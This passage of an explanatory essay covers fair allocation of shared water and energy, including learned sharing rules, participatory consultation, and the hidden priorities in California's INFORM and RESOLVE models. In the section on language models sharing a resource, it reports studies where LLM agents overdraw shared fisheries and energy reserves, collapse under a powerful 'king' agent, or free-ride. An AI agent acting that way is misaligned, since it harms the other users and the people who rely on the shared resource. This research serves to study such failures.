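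The simulated reservoir dispute in Chile shows why that worry is justified. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues based their language-model characters on nine interviews and a survey of 293 water users. In the two scenarios without the river association and an environmental group, 42 characters began in favour of the reservoir, 41 against and 22 neutral. In all four scenarios, all the characters opposed the reservoir within 7 to 14 simulated months. Real disputes rarely end in unanimity, and *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which groups of language models expressed less varied views than people. The simulation might help an agency prepare for arguments about fairness, but the agency can't use it to find out what the people of the Longaví want.

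*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) supports the same limit. It tested models on an affordable-housing experiment and concludes that they may help researchers try out survey questions, but that matching people's average response in one comparison doesn't make models a substitute for the residents affected.

Hausladen and colleagues asked 200 online participants to act as citizens of an invented city and vote on a street redesign adapted from one in Lausanne, with bike lanes, more greenery and fewer parking spaces. Some learned about it from text and pictures, others from narrated video. Everyone then questioned two language-model chatbots, one that gave facts and one that drew out trade-offs. The video group remembered more about the project and more often named who would benefit. A city could test its own briefing material this way before a real vote.

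None of the work on water or land determined an actual decision. The Lausanne-style vote was hypothetical, and nobody in Chile made a decision about the reservoir. Responses to the water commission only "informed" its recommendations, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission for Water*, and ministers would then respond and consult again. Fulay and Roy studied their tool's effect on the discussion, not on campus policy.

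### Four objections, and what can be done about them

Hausladen and colleagues cite work on "participation washing", in which an organisation gives people no power over a decision and asks for their opinions mainly to make the decision look better. A water agency can reply that advice can improve a decision without binding anyone, and that it can't hand over its legal duties to whoever attends a meeting. That defence is fair if the agency is candid about the limits. It should state beforehand which numbers people can change, and afterwards publish what it changed and why it rejected other suggestions. If it can't name any such numbers, it would do better not to hold the consultation.

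Comments from professionals can also obscure residents' views. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) covers 96,604 comments on land use from meetings in 115 Californian cities. A language model rated 24,516 of them as strongly in favour of development and 13,145 as strongly against. But the speakers counted as public include developers, permit applicants and their representatives, so an official who saw only the totals might think residents wanted more building by nearly two to one. It would be better to record each speaker's role and report the groups separately than to exclude developers, who know the project and may be the only people in the room who speak for its future tenants.

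People who stayed at home will still be missing. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that deliberation depends on speaking well, so it can reinforce existing imbalances of power, and that language models can help with the language barrier but introduce biases of their own. Organisers can also offer practical help. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour. According to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), the organisers of a British panel on energy demand provided computer equipment, technical support and a counsellor, and had an independent evaluator assess the process.

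Learning from people's choices can also repeat their prejudices. Das cites the "God committee" in Seattle, which decided in the 1960s who would receive dialysis, then a scarce treatment for kidney failure. He quotes Levine's 2009 finding that the committee relied on "criteria of social worth heavily weighted toward economic status". A program fitted to the committee's choices would have given wealth a positive weight and applied it to every later patient, and its decisions would have seemed objective in a way the committee's did not.

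Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding each recipient organisation's type and address, which might have indicated its clients' race, sex or age. But neighbourhood income stayed in the model, and it can indicate some of the same things. The fitted models did make people's priorities visible, though. Staff in Pittsburgh discovered that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, which nobody had noticed when they made the choices by hand. A committee that saw how much weight it gave to wealth might at least have had to defend it. Designers can also exclude certain facts, whatever the participants prefer, but then they need to explain who gave them that authority.

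Finally, a minority with a strong claim can lose a vote. Suppose the distant pantry in the Borda example has empty shelves. The staff's models may still rank it last because of the drive, and it then gets 89 points however badly it needs the food. Supporters of the method can answer that the pantry will move up the list as the weeks since its last donation add up, so it should win before long. The method can also give a small group more votes than its size would suggest. In Pittsburgh, however, this favoured the organisation in charge, as each member of staff had about 15 votes and each person from a recipient organisation had 3.

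Waiting for a later turn doesn't help a wetland that dries out this summer. In the example basin, the authority could set aside the 43 units that households, food plots and the wetland need, and let the claimants vote only on how to divide the other 57. The irrigators would still have real influence, but they couldn't vote away the water the wetland's birds need. A law or a court has to enforce those minimums, because they would offer very little protection if the same majority could vote to change them.

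## Letting a system learn the sharing rule

When claimants vote on a sharing rule, they have to guess how people will behave under it. A rule that looks fair this season may lead some farmers to stop cleaning the canal, leaving less water to divide next season. A designer can reduce the guesswork by having a program test many rules on simulated people and keep the one that works best by the designer's own definition.

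Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used reinforcement learning to find a sharing rule, then tested it on real people playing for money.

### A game about paying back

Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a planner hands out units from the pool. The players keep some of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40% before going back into the pool. If the pool falls to zero, it can't recover.

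If the planner hands out everything, the pool stays full as long as players return about 71% of what they receive, because 0.714 × 1.4 is about 1. The group can then keep about 57 units a round indefinitely. But if the planner ignores who returns what, each player earns more by keeping everything and letting the others refill the pool.

Koster and colleagues first wrote a family of simple rules by hand, with a number w between 0 and 1 that sets how equal the shares are:

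offer = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

Suppose four players each receive 50 units and return 40, 40, 20 and 0. The 100 returned units grow to 140, which the planner then divides.

| Rule | A (returned 40) | B (returned 40) | C (returned 20) | D (returned 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 45.5 | 45.5 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
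| Proportional (w = 0) | 56 | 56 | 28 | 0 |

The proportional rule here divides the resource by what each player last returned, whereas the one for claims problems divides it by the size of each claim. A player who returns nothing in one round, as D did, is offered nothing in the next. That player then has nothing to return, so every later offer is also zero.

### Training on simulated players

Training a planner by trial and error on real people would require far too many of them. Koster and colleagues therefore collected 537 games under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each simulated player receives nine numbers (the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool) and predicts how much a person would return. It also has a memory, so earlier rounds can affect its prediction.

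The program then trained the planner on these simulated players. It ran a batch of games, added up everything the players had kept, adjusted the planner's internal numbers to raise that total, and repeated the process 500,000 times. The planner could offer any player any share of the pool and leave some of it unallocated, without having to follow the formula above.

In the first experiment, 160 new groups of four people played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each rule.

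| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | How many of those still had all four players | Gini coefficient of what players kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

The total that players kept, which Koster and colleagues call the surplus, was about 150% greater under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Equal sharing produced a low Gini coefficient, but the pool usually ran dry and everybody ended up with little.

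The simulated players closely predicted how the new groups behaved. That was essential, because a planner trained on unrealistic people might learn to exploit behaviour that real people don't show. But the real players came from the same recruitment website and played the same game, so the result doesn't show that anyone could simulate a valley of farmers equally well.

### From a neural network to a rule people can read

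The learned planner shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable players when it was low. To check that the size of the pool caused this shift, Koster and colleagues gave the planner false pool sizes in simulated games, and its offers changed accordingly. The planner also cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

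Koster and colleagues then tried to reproduce this behaviour with a rule they could explain. This is called distilling a policy. They went back to their formula and let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (pool ÷ 200)^k

The best of the 101 values of the exponent k tried on the simulated players was k = 22. With such a high exponent, sharing is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

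| Pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

In the example with 140 units, D gets almost nothing at first. If the others return 80% of their offers, the pool grows by 12% a round. D's next two offers are about 0.2 and 2.4 units, and if D also returns 80% of the 2.4 units, its next offer is about 34. So the rule reproduces the temporary exclusion without recording who is being punished. A lower exponent would let D back in sooner, but with an offer too small to make much difference to the pool.

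In a second experiment, the distilled rule and the learned planner produced similar surpluses, both larger than the proportional rule's, and the distilled rule produced the least inequality. Koster and colleagues then trained new simulated players on 990 games and used those players to train a second planner. In the third experiment, with 80 groups for each rule, this planner produced a larger surplus than the distilled rule but again more inequality.

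The players still preferred the distilled rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. One likely reason is that their instructions explained how it worked. The manager of the pool would give to everyone when the pool was full and favour those who had returned most when it was low. Players under the learned planner read only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

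The experiment therefore can't separate people's liking for the rule from their liking for an explanation. The lower inequality may also have helped. But a water agency would face the same difficulty, because a neural network is much harder to explain to a farmer than a one-line formula. The people who would have to live under the rule should decide whether the extra surplus is worth the weaker explanation.

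Experience also seems to matter. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. The surplus rose from the first game to the third under the second learned planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the players under that rule had read exactly how much they could all keep without shrinking the pool.

### Votes as the objective

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had earlier trained a planner with votes, rather than surplus, as the reward in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In their game, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three all receive the same amount, at most 10. Players put coins into a fund, which grows by 60%, and the planner divides the proceeds. After playing ten rounds under each of two planners, the group votes on which one to play under again.

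The learned rule was compared with three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three players have 2 each and put in everything. The 11 coins grow to 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8 | 3.2 |
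| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they have, but the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. In the experiments, rich players under this rule gave less when the others had less.

The learned planner followed a similar principle but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. It won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they received.

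Majority voting could have led the planner to favour the three poorer players at the expense of the rich one. A planner trained on simulated players who simply maximised their own earnings roughly followed this pattern. The rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and 57.2% of people preferred the planner trained on imitations of real players over this one.

But the rich player was protected only because the others needed those coins. Irrigators who deprive a wetland of water lose nothing by it, at least not soon enough to affect this year's vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger to minorities and suggest adding protections to the objective. They also say their results don't support "AI government", and present the method as a way to develop policies for elected people to adopt or reject.

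### When people share several pools

Many farmers draw on more than one source, and a well-connected farmer may belong to several water groups. Qin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 individuals in a network, each at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Individuals either contribute or don't, and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Those whose resources fall too low can't contribute.

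Equal sharing again led to collapse. Under proportional sharing, only about half the population contributed, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, a learned planner raised contributions to nearly 100%, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. The planner was rewarded for the average amount of resources people held, not for equality.

Qin and colleagues distilled this planner into a simpler rule that mixes equal sharing, proportional sharing and leaving resources with the individual at the centre of the pool. The proportions depend on how many connections that individual has and how rich the group is. Poorly connected individuals sometimes keep nearly half of their own pool, while hubs share more equally with their neighbours. In longer runs on new networks, the distilled rule gave steadier results than the planner, whose results worsened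 on some networks. The distilled rule may have left out behaviour that worked only on the training networks.

Qin and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate simpler rules, including a version of the rule that Koster and colleagues had distilled. When that rule was included, training succeeded in seven of eight runs. Training failed in all eight runs when the planner had no rules to imitate, and in all eight when it imitated only equal and proportional sharing. The study therefore provides only partly independent support for letting the degree of equality depend on resources.

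On ordinary networks where everyone has the same number of connections, the distilled rule reverses part of the earlier finding. It gives equal sharing a weight of about 40% in the very poorest groups, compared with 1% in somewhat richer ones. The two rules don't directly contradict each other, because Qin and colleagues measure what group members own, while Koster and colleagues measure what is in the pool. But in the network model, people who become too poor can't contribute, which makes it worth supporting them. A designer who copied either rule without checking what happens to the poorest people could choose the wrong one for a drought. The network study also involved no human players, so it can't show how people would respond to either rule.

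### Language models that share a resource

In the experiments above, a program divides the resource among users. Other researchers study language models that act as the users. This matters if farms and households start letting software agents request water or power for them.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month. When the lake is full, they can catch 10 tons each without shrinking the stock. They talk after every catch. Most of the 15 models tested never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, but its groups succeeded in only 53.3% of runs.

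Adding a greedy newcomer reduced GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3%. Letting the agents talk helped, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes that prompt, which also states how much can be taken before the resource shrinks. The prompt's improvement may therefore come partly from this number, which a water agency could simply publish.

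Newer models can do much better when all the agents have equal power, but some fail more often when one agent has more power than the rest. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a game with the same incentive to overuse the resource as Hardin's pasture. With equal agents, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o sustained the resource in all five runs. Borah then made one agent a "king" that could see what the others had taken and take as much of the rest as it liked. GPT-4o still succeeded every time, but o3 succeeded in only two runs and GPT-5 in none. Five runs is a small sample, but GPT-5's drop from five successes to none is hard to dismiss. A river authority would learn little from a test with equal agents about a canal where one user controls the main gate.

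Scarcity can lead agents to overuse a shared resource even when no ruler controls it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agents managing households that produce some of their own electricity and share a reserve. Together the households need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. It refills fastest when it is half full, and the researchers varied that top rate from 13.75 kWh a round down to 9.17. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the households needed, and all overdrew it when it couldn't.

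At the lowest rate, the shortfall was initially 1.83 kWh a night, and each household could have covered its part by using less than 5% less electricity at night. Instead, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below half. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group could have sustained the reserve, as could self-interested users who gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions told them to protect their own supply but didn't ask them to preserve the reserve. This suggests that a designer should build in a limit on withdrawals rather than expect such agents to work one out. Two of the three models are small, cheap versions, so stronger ones may do better. However, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models built to reason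 at length became free riders in a related game.

Some standard measures can also be misleading. In one game from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Qwen 3.5 Flash had the lowest Gini coefficient of eight models, 0.034. As with equal sharing among people, inequality was low because there was little to share. Qwen's runs also ended soonest, after an average of 2.8 rounds, compared with 10.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

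None of this is good evidence about how farmers behave. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) points out that a model can react to a falling balance, but nothing that happens during the game changes its underlying policy. A farmer who loses a crop, by contrast, may well behave differently for years.

### What a river authority could use

The experiments with people mainly test incentives. Koster and colleagues studied whether players will return some of what they receive if the planner responds well. An irrigation authority has similar problems with canal maintenance, metering and pumping limits. The results suggest that penalties should be short and that excluded people need a way to regain access. But a player who misses a few rounds of the game loses pence, while a farmer who gets no water for five turns in July may lose the crop.

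The 2025 game has no conflicts between different kinds of claim. All four players start the same, and Koster and colleagues designed the planner so that if two players swapped seats, they would swap offers too. This is sensible for a game, but it means the planner can't take account of an irrigator's older right. It receives offers, returns and the size of the pool, but nothing from a claims register about law, need or prior use. The 2022 game has rich and poor players, but the researchers assigned those positions at random, so nobody had earned or inherited their wealth.

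The distilled rule could dry out the wetland in the example basin. Suppose a full pool is 160 units, enough to meet every claim, and the wetland contributes no labour or money. The wetland needs at least 15 units to avoid drying out, but the rule gives it less than a thousandth of a unit when the pool holds the usual 100, and only about 9 units when it holds 150. The Taos irrigators' drought rule puts survival first, but a planner that maximises total surplus would adopt such a rule only if the survivors would contribute something in return.

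Designers could add prior rights to the planner's inputs and survival needs to its constraints, but they would have to decide before training how much each one counts. They also choose the reward. A reward based on total surplus values a unit equally whoever keeps it, and one based on votes gives every voter the same weight, including those with little at stake.

A learned policy may be safest as a source of proposals. In the example basin, the authority could set aside the 43 units for essential needs and train a planner on a simulation of how people maintain the canal and use the remaining units. It could then distil the result into a rule and test that rule separately, since it may behave differently from the planner. Claimants such as irrigators and smallholders could debate the exponent directly, because they can see what it changes. It sets how full the pool must be before equal sharing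 gets half the weight, which is 97% at an exponent of 22, 87% at 5 and 50% at 1.

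## Finding the priorities hidden in a model

Irrigators and smallholders can argue over an exponent only if they know it exists. Many allocators rank people just as firmly through numbers labelled as something else, such as prices, maintenance costs or sample days. The engineers who chose these numbers may never have thought of them as a ranking.

### A ranking made of prices

Suppose the river authority in the example basin asks a consultant to maximise the total value of the water. The instruction sounds neutral because it doesn't mention any group. The consultant estimates that a unit is worth 10 to the town, 3 to the upstream irrigators and 2 to the smallholders. Nobody has priced the wetland, so its water counts as 0 in the spreadsheet. With 100 units available, the program allocates 30 to the town, 60 to the irrigators, 10 to the smallholders and none to the wetland.

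Strict seniority produced the same four amounts, although the consultant never looked at water rights. The smallholders could lobby to change a law that ranks them third. They might find the consultant's version harder to fight, because a price of 2 looks like a fact about their crops.

Suppose the wetland's officer commissions a survey to value its water. The middle column below shows how the program uses the result. Amounts are for the town, irrigators, smallholders and wetland, in that order.

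| Value of the wetland's first unit | If every unit is worth as much as the first | If each unit is worth less than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 60, 10, 0 | 27.9, 46.0, 26.0, 0 |
| 2.5 | 30, 60, 0, 10 | 26.7, 38.2, 18.2, 16.9 |
| 3.5 | 30, 40, 0, 30 | 26.5, 36.7, 16.7, 20.0 |

At a value of 2.5, the wetland gets all the smallholders' water. At 3.5, it gets its full claim, the irrigators' allocation drops to 40, and the smallholders still get nothing. Raising the value from 2.1 to 2.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 triples the wetland's water.

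As with the fixed price for the mist at Snoqualmie Falls, the allocation jumps because the objective is linear. A claimant's thirtieth unit adds as much to the total as its first. At a value of 2.5, each unit moved from the smallholders to the wetland raises the total by 0.5, so the program keeps moving water until the smallholders have none left or the wetland's claim is full.

Few people value every unit of water equally, since a household needs the first units to survive and may use the last ones on the lawn. In the right-hand column, the value of an extra unit starts at the same figures but falls steadily to zero as the claimant approaches its full claim. The program then divides the water so that one more unit would be worth the same to everyone who receives any. Raising the wetland's starting value from 2.5 to 3.5 now brings it about 3 more units instead of 20, but a starting value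 of 0 still gets it no water.

To help draw those curves for a model of 54 dams on the Connecticut River, ecologists spent two days at a workshop defining how much the size and timing of flows matter to mussels, fish and floodplains. According to Conservation Gateway's *Appendix J Connecticut River Optimization Model*, their answers shaped penalties that vary with the flow and the month. This method includes wildlife in the model's objective without assigning it a dollar value. But ecological knowledge can't settle how large those penalties should be relative to the ones for hydropower or water supply.

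### INFORM and the forgotten exceptions

Real models have far more than four prices. Ziaja, a law professor who used to work for California's energy agencies, examined two models that the state uses and traced how people had built them.

The first, INFORM (Integrated Forecast and Reservoir Management), helps run the reservoirs of the Sacramento River, which supplies farms and cities, generates power and provides habitat for fish. The main decision is when to release water. For the large dams, the US Army Corps of Engineers sets a maximum water level for each month, mostly using weather records from before the mid-twentieth century. Few of the operating rules account for other dams on the same river, and one manual requires coordination with a dam that was never built.

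INFORM analyzes the reservoirs together, using weather and climate forecasts. A water manager draws the river as a network, enters details such as the number of turbines and chooses how far ahead to look. The program returns a set of options and shows how each would affect the different uses, and the manager decides. In April 2015, during a severe drought, the Georgia Water Resources Institute's *2015 Water Resources Assessment for Northern California* used INFORM to project that the year's hydropower would be 75% of what an average year would yield from the same starting storage.

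INFORM compares options by assigning numerical values to the competing goals, with flood control at the top and hydropower at the bottom. On the actual river, agencies negotiate over such priorities and sometimes go to court. Ziaja (2017), in *Rules and Values in Virtual Optimization of California Hydropower*, describes the rules inside INFORM and a similar model as centrally controlled and "without the possibility of conflict".

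In a trial lasting several years, the developers ran INFORM alongside the real reservoirs and found that its simulated decisions served every goal better than actual operations did. The result is encouraging, but the simulation did not include the real system's dozen agencies with their separate rules. INFORM also leaves out how releases affect water temperature for threatened species, so a good habitat score doesn't show that the water would have been cool enough for the fish.

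Reservoir operators told the designers that in some circumstances they felt free to depart slightly from the regulations, and the designers wrote these exceptions into the program along with the written law. This was sensible, since a model of the regulations alone would have misdescribed how people run the river. But when Ziaja later asked what the exceptions were, none of the researchers she interviewed could remember.

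Suppose a gate operator in the example basin lets the irrigators take 2 extra units every August because nobody has ever complained. This habit may end when the operator retires, but once it is in the code, it continues, and the smallholders downstream can't object to a rule that nobody remembers making. A designer who includes such an exception should record who described it, why it exists and when somebody must review it.

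### RESOLVE and the days that stand for a year

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, uses a program called RESOLVE to plan future power supply. The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics built it after a 2015 law required utilities to submit long-term plans. RESOLVE's objective is to minimize the cost of new power plants and storage, with forecast demand, a limit on greenhouse gases and a reliability requirement as constraints.

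The version of RESOLVE that Ziaja studied used the weather on 37 separate days to represent a year. It divided the grid into eleven zones and left out the local lines inside them, so it couldn't show whether one neighbourhood's wires would fail before another's. These simplifications let planners test many scenarios quickly. Hawaii and a group of utilities in the Pacific Northwest have also used RESOLVE. Ziaja worries that people treat the model's results as instructions.

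Even the choice of days to model can favour one technology over another. In the 2022–2023 planning cycle, RESOLVE required every battery or reservoir to end a sample day with as much stored energy as it had at the start. A battery that charges at noon and empties at night could do well under that rule, but storage that saves Sunday's wind energy for a still Thursday got no credit for doing so. The effect was similar to setting a weight against long-duration storage, though nobody had set one.

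The CPUC's *Final 2025 Inputs and Assumptions* (2026) describes a newer version of RESOLVE with 36 sample days drawn from 23 years of weather. The days are weighted differently, so 30 November 2013 represents 4.5% of the year, or about 16 days, while 12 December 2014 represents 0.3%, or about one. The CPUC found that using more than 30 to 40 days would reduce the error very little. RESOLVE can now also track stored energy from day to day through a whole year, although staff were still studying the effects and deciding whether to use this feature.

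The main Californian zone is now split into three, one for each large private utility. Power flowing from Southern California Edison's area to Pacific Gas and Electric's has an initial limit of 3,000 megawatts, so the program no longer treats a solar farm in the south as able to supply any city in the north. The program can spend money to expand that connection if doing so lowers the total cost.

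A more revealing change concerns the fixed upkeep costs of old gas plants. RESOLVE decides whether to keep each group of plants by comparing these costs with the group's contribution to reliability. For several planning cycles, the CPUC held the costs constant as the plants aged. CPUC staff and outside participants worried that the figure was too low and would make RESOLVE keep too many gas plants.

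The CPUC first proposed raising a gas plant's assumed upkeep cost by 1% a year from age 40. In the final version, the cost rises in a straight line from age 30 to age 50, when it reaches the cost of rebuilding the plant. Suppose upkeep starts at $20 a year for each unit of capacity, and rebuilding costs the equivalent of $100 a year. At age 50, upkeep would be about $22 under the first proposal and $100 under the final one. This assumption matters a great deal to people living beside an ageing gas plant, but they would be unlikely to find it in the spreadsheet because it isn't labelled as a priority.

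Some preferences are even harder to notice. RESOLVE adds a charge when power crosses certain boundaries between zones. For some plants outside California that have contracts to supply the state, the CPUC set this charge to zero, partly to make the program less likely to curtail the ones that produce no emissions. The CPUC states this choice openly and may have good reasons for it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about transmission costs.

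A member of RESOLVE's advisory group told Ziaja that the program "is deterministic and doesn't model uncertainty". It still finds the best plan for one set of assumptions, even though fuel prices, regulations and plant closures may turn out differently. Sonoma Clean Power (2026), a local public electricity supplier, chose its own plan using methods that look for decisions likely to work well in many possible futures. It has urged the CPUC to do something similar for the whole state.

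### Who advised, and who decided

Both programs had advisory groups, but the groups had very different powers.

| | INFORM | RESOLVE |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | People the researchers, funders or existing members suggested | Anyone, in theory |
| Who took part | Agency staff and researchers | People whose jobs already involved energy planning |
| What their views counted for | The group decided by consensus | Advice only |
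| Who settled disagreements | Members and researchers, by discussion | A judge at the CPUC made a recommendation, and the commission decided |
| What outsiders can inspect | Inputs, through public records requests, but not the forgotten exceptions | Code, inputs and results |

INFORM's group had real influence, since its members added reservoirs to the model and had to approve any findings before the researchers published them. But the attendees listed for its five meetings between 2003 and 2006 in *Role of Knowledge Networks and Boundary Organizations in Coproduction* (Ziaja, 2019) came from research centres and from agencies responsible for water, weather, energy and flood control. The list includes no city, irrigation district, tribe or wildlife agency. The lead researchers also wanted to keep the public and press away because they feared people would misunderstand terms such as "risk".

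The RESOLVE meetings were open, but highly technical and held during working hours. Small organisations sometimes shared the work of writing comments. The new gas costs suggest that those comments could matter, but participants had no vote. Ziaja adds that the utilities' opinions and current politics could influence the result in practice.

Ziaja found that RESOLVE, though simpler and more open than INFORM, was less well understood. Even informed members of RESOLVE's group often misunderstood its limits, while she found no sign of this among INFORM's members, who were all experts with a background in research or government service. But INFORM also depended on trust. California's Department of Water Resources at first declined to support it because the mathematics was too complex. The researchers' supporters then brought in a respected water expert, who endorsed the project but admitted that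 he didn't understand the mathematics either.

Ziaja's account of INFORM is fairly sympathetic. Her supervisor from 2014 to 2017 was the official who had championed the project's funding, and he introduced her to people she interviewed. Still, she reports the forgotten exceptions and the exclusion of the public, both of which reflect poorly on the project.

By June 2018 the Department of Water Resources was using INFORM, but only for the Sacramento River, because it lacked the money to include the San Joaquin. Ziaja's articles don't report any later attempt to reconstruct the exceptions. According to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a separate programme is bringing weather forecasts into dam operations at Lake Oroville and New Bullards Bar, two reservoirs in the Sacramento basin. The programme could eventually reduce the need for a workaround like INFORM, but it isn't evidence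 that INFORM has changed.

### Questions to ask before running anything

Ziaja turned her comparison into a set of questions for lawyers, advocates and officials. They appear here in plainer words.

| Subject | About the model | About the people who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How does it represent laws and conflicts? Do its weights, and the way it picks a solution, match how people really decide? What do its simplifications hide? | Who decided what was uncertain? Whom did they tell, and how? |
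| Transparency | Can somebody explain how it reaches a result? Are there parts that nobody can explain? Can outsiders check the inputs and settings? | Who took part in designing and installing it, and can the public find out? |
| Collaboration | Did outside participants advise or decide? Did the model use what they knew? | Who chose them, and on what grounds? Could they invite others or change the procedure? Who settled disputes with the designers? |

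An agency can use the table as a form, with a name, date and document beside every answer. The last row needs a specific answer, such as "the judge rejected the proposal, for these reasons", rather than "we consulted stakeholders". "Nobody remembers" is also a useful answer because it identifies a setting that somebody needs to reconstruct or remove.

Gore-Mann, Le and Ayyagari (2023), in *Making Participation in Algorithm-Assisted Decisionmaking in Climate Investments More Accessible and Equitable*, call the questions a starting point for finding possible biases. Ziaja says the questions are mainly about whether the process was fair and don't produce a verdict. She also doubts that more participation always helps, since a badly run process can increase mistrust. She expects the questions to be most useful to advocacy groups that already have some technical staff.

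Even if a model passes every question in the table, its allocation could still leave the smallholders with nothing. Somebody has to change the inputs and run the model again to find out who loses.

### Tests that expose the ranking

The first test is to vary the weights one at a time, rerunning the program after each adjustment and recording the point at which anyone's allocation changes. The table lists these points for the consultant's original prices in the example basin.

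| Claimant | Price used | The result changes if the price is | New amounts (town, irrigators, smallholders, wetland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 | Below 2 | 0, 60, 40, 0 |
| Upstream irrigators | 3 | Below 2 | 30, 30, 40, 0 |
| Smallholders | 2 | Above 3 | 30, 30, 40, 0 |
| Wetland | 0 | Above 2 | 30, 60, 0, 10 |

The town's price could be wrong by three quarters without affecting anybody at this level of supply, so the authority has little reason to spend its research budget refining it. The estimates for the two groups of farmers need much more care, because the allocation of 30 units depends on which is higher.

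Changing one price at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Lowering the irrigators' price to 2.4 or raising the smallholders' price to 2.5 changes nothing on its own, but doing both raises the smallholders' allocation from 10 units to 40. The authority should also repeat the test for dry years, because with only 50 units available, the town loses all its water as soon as its price drops below 3.

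The next test is to drop one constraint at a time. Suppose the authority keeps the consultant's prices but guarantees 12 units for households, 16 for food plots and 15 for the wetland.

| Guarantee removed | Town | Upstream irrigators | Smallholders | Wetland | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 39 | 16 | 15 | 449 |
| Households | 30 | 39 | 16 | 15 | 449 |
| Food plots | 30 | 55 | 0 | 15 | 465 |
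| Wetland | 30 | 54 | 16 | 0 | 494 |

The household guarantee has no effect here because the town's high price already secures its water. The other two guarantee water to people and wildlife that would otherwise get none, and in both cases the water comes from the irrigators. The last column gives the cost of each guarantee in the consultant's terms, 16 for the food plots and 45 for the wetland. Those figures depend on the same doubtful prices and include nothing for the wetland's gain.

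Removing a constraint can also reveal that a model's conclusion was built into its setup. Ziaja reports that a utility in the Pacific Northwest regularly argued that it couldn't close its old coal plants without making the power supply unreliable, and cited its model as proof. But the utility had set up the model to exclude any future without those plants. When the utility removed that restriction, the results indicated that it could close plants and keep the supply reliable. Ziaja doesn't name the utility, and her source is a single interview with a CPUC employee, so the story is a useful warning but weak evidence of how often this happens. An engineer could make the same mistake in the example basin by fixing the irrigators' share at 60 units and then citing the model's results as proof that it can't be reduced.

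A third test is to swap two claimants' labels and change nothing else. Suppose the record with the 60-unit claim is now labelled "smallholders" and the one with the 40-unit claim is labelled "upstream irrigators". Because the consultant attached prices to the names, the program gives the first record 30 units instead of 60 and the second 40 instead of 10, so the label alone shifts 30 units. Under the proportional rule, the swap would not change either allocation.

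A difference isn't necessarily unfair, since the label may stand for an older right or a more valuable crop. The designer should then replace the label with the right's date or the crop's income, so that people can check the fact and dispute its importance. The test can also miss indirect advantages. Ziaja notes that environmental models seldom contain data tied directly to a person's race or sex, but a pipe's diameter or a farm's distance from the main canal might still separate the same groups, so those details are worth swapping too.

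The last step is to list everything in the claims register that has neither a value in the objective nor a constraint to protect it. For the consultant's first model, the list would include the wetland, the food that smallholders eat rather than sell, and the water that others use after it drains from the irrigators' fields. INFORM's list would include stream temperature, and RESOLVE's would include the contracts that grid operators can require for particular power plants. Ziaja says these contracts can shift market prices.

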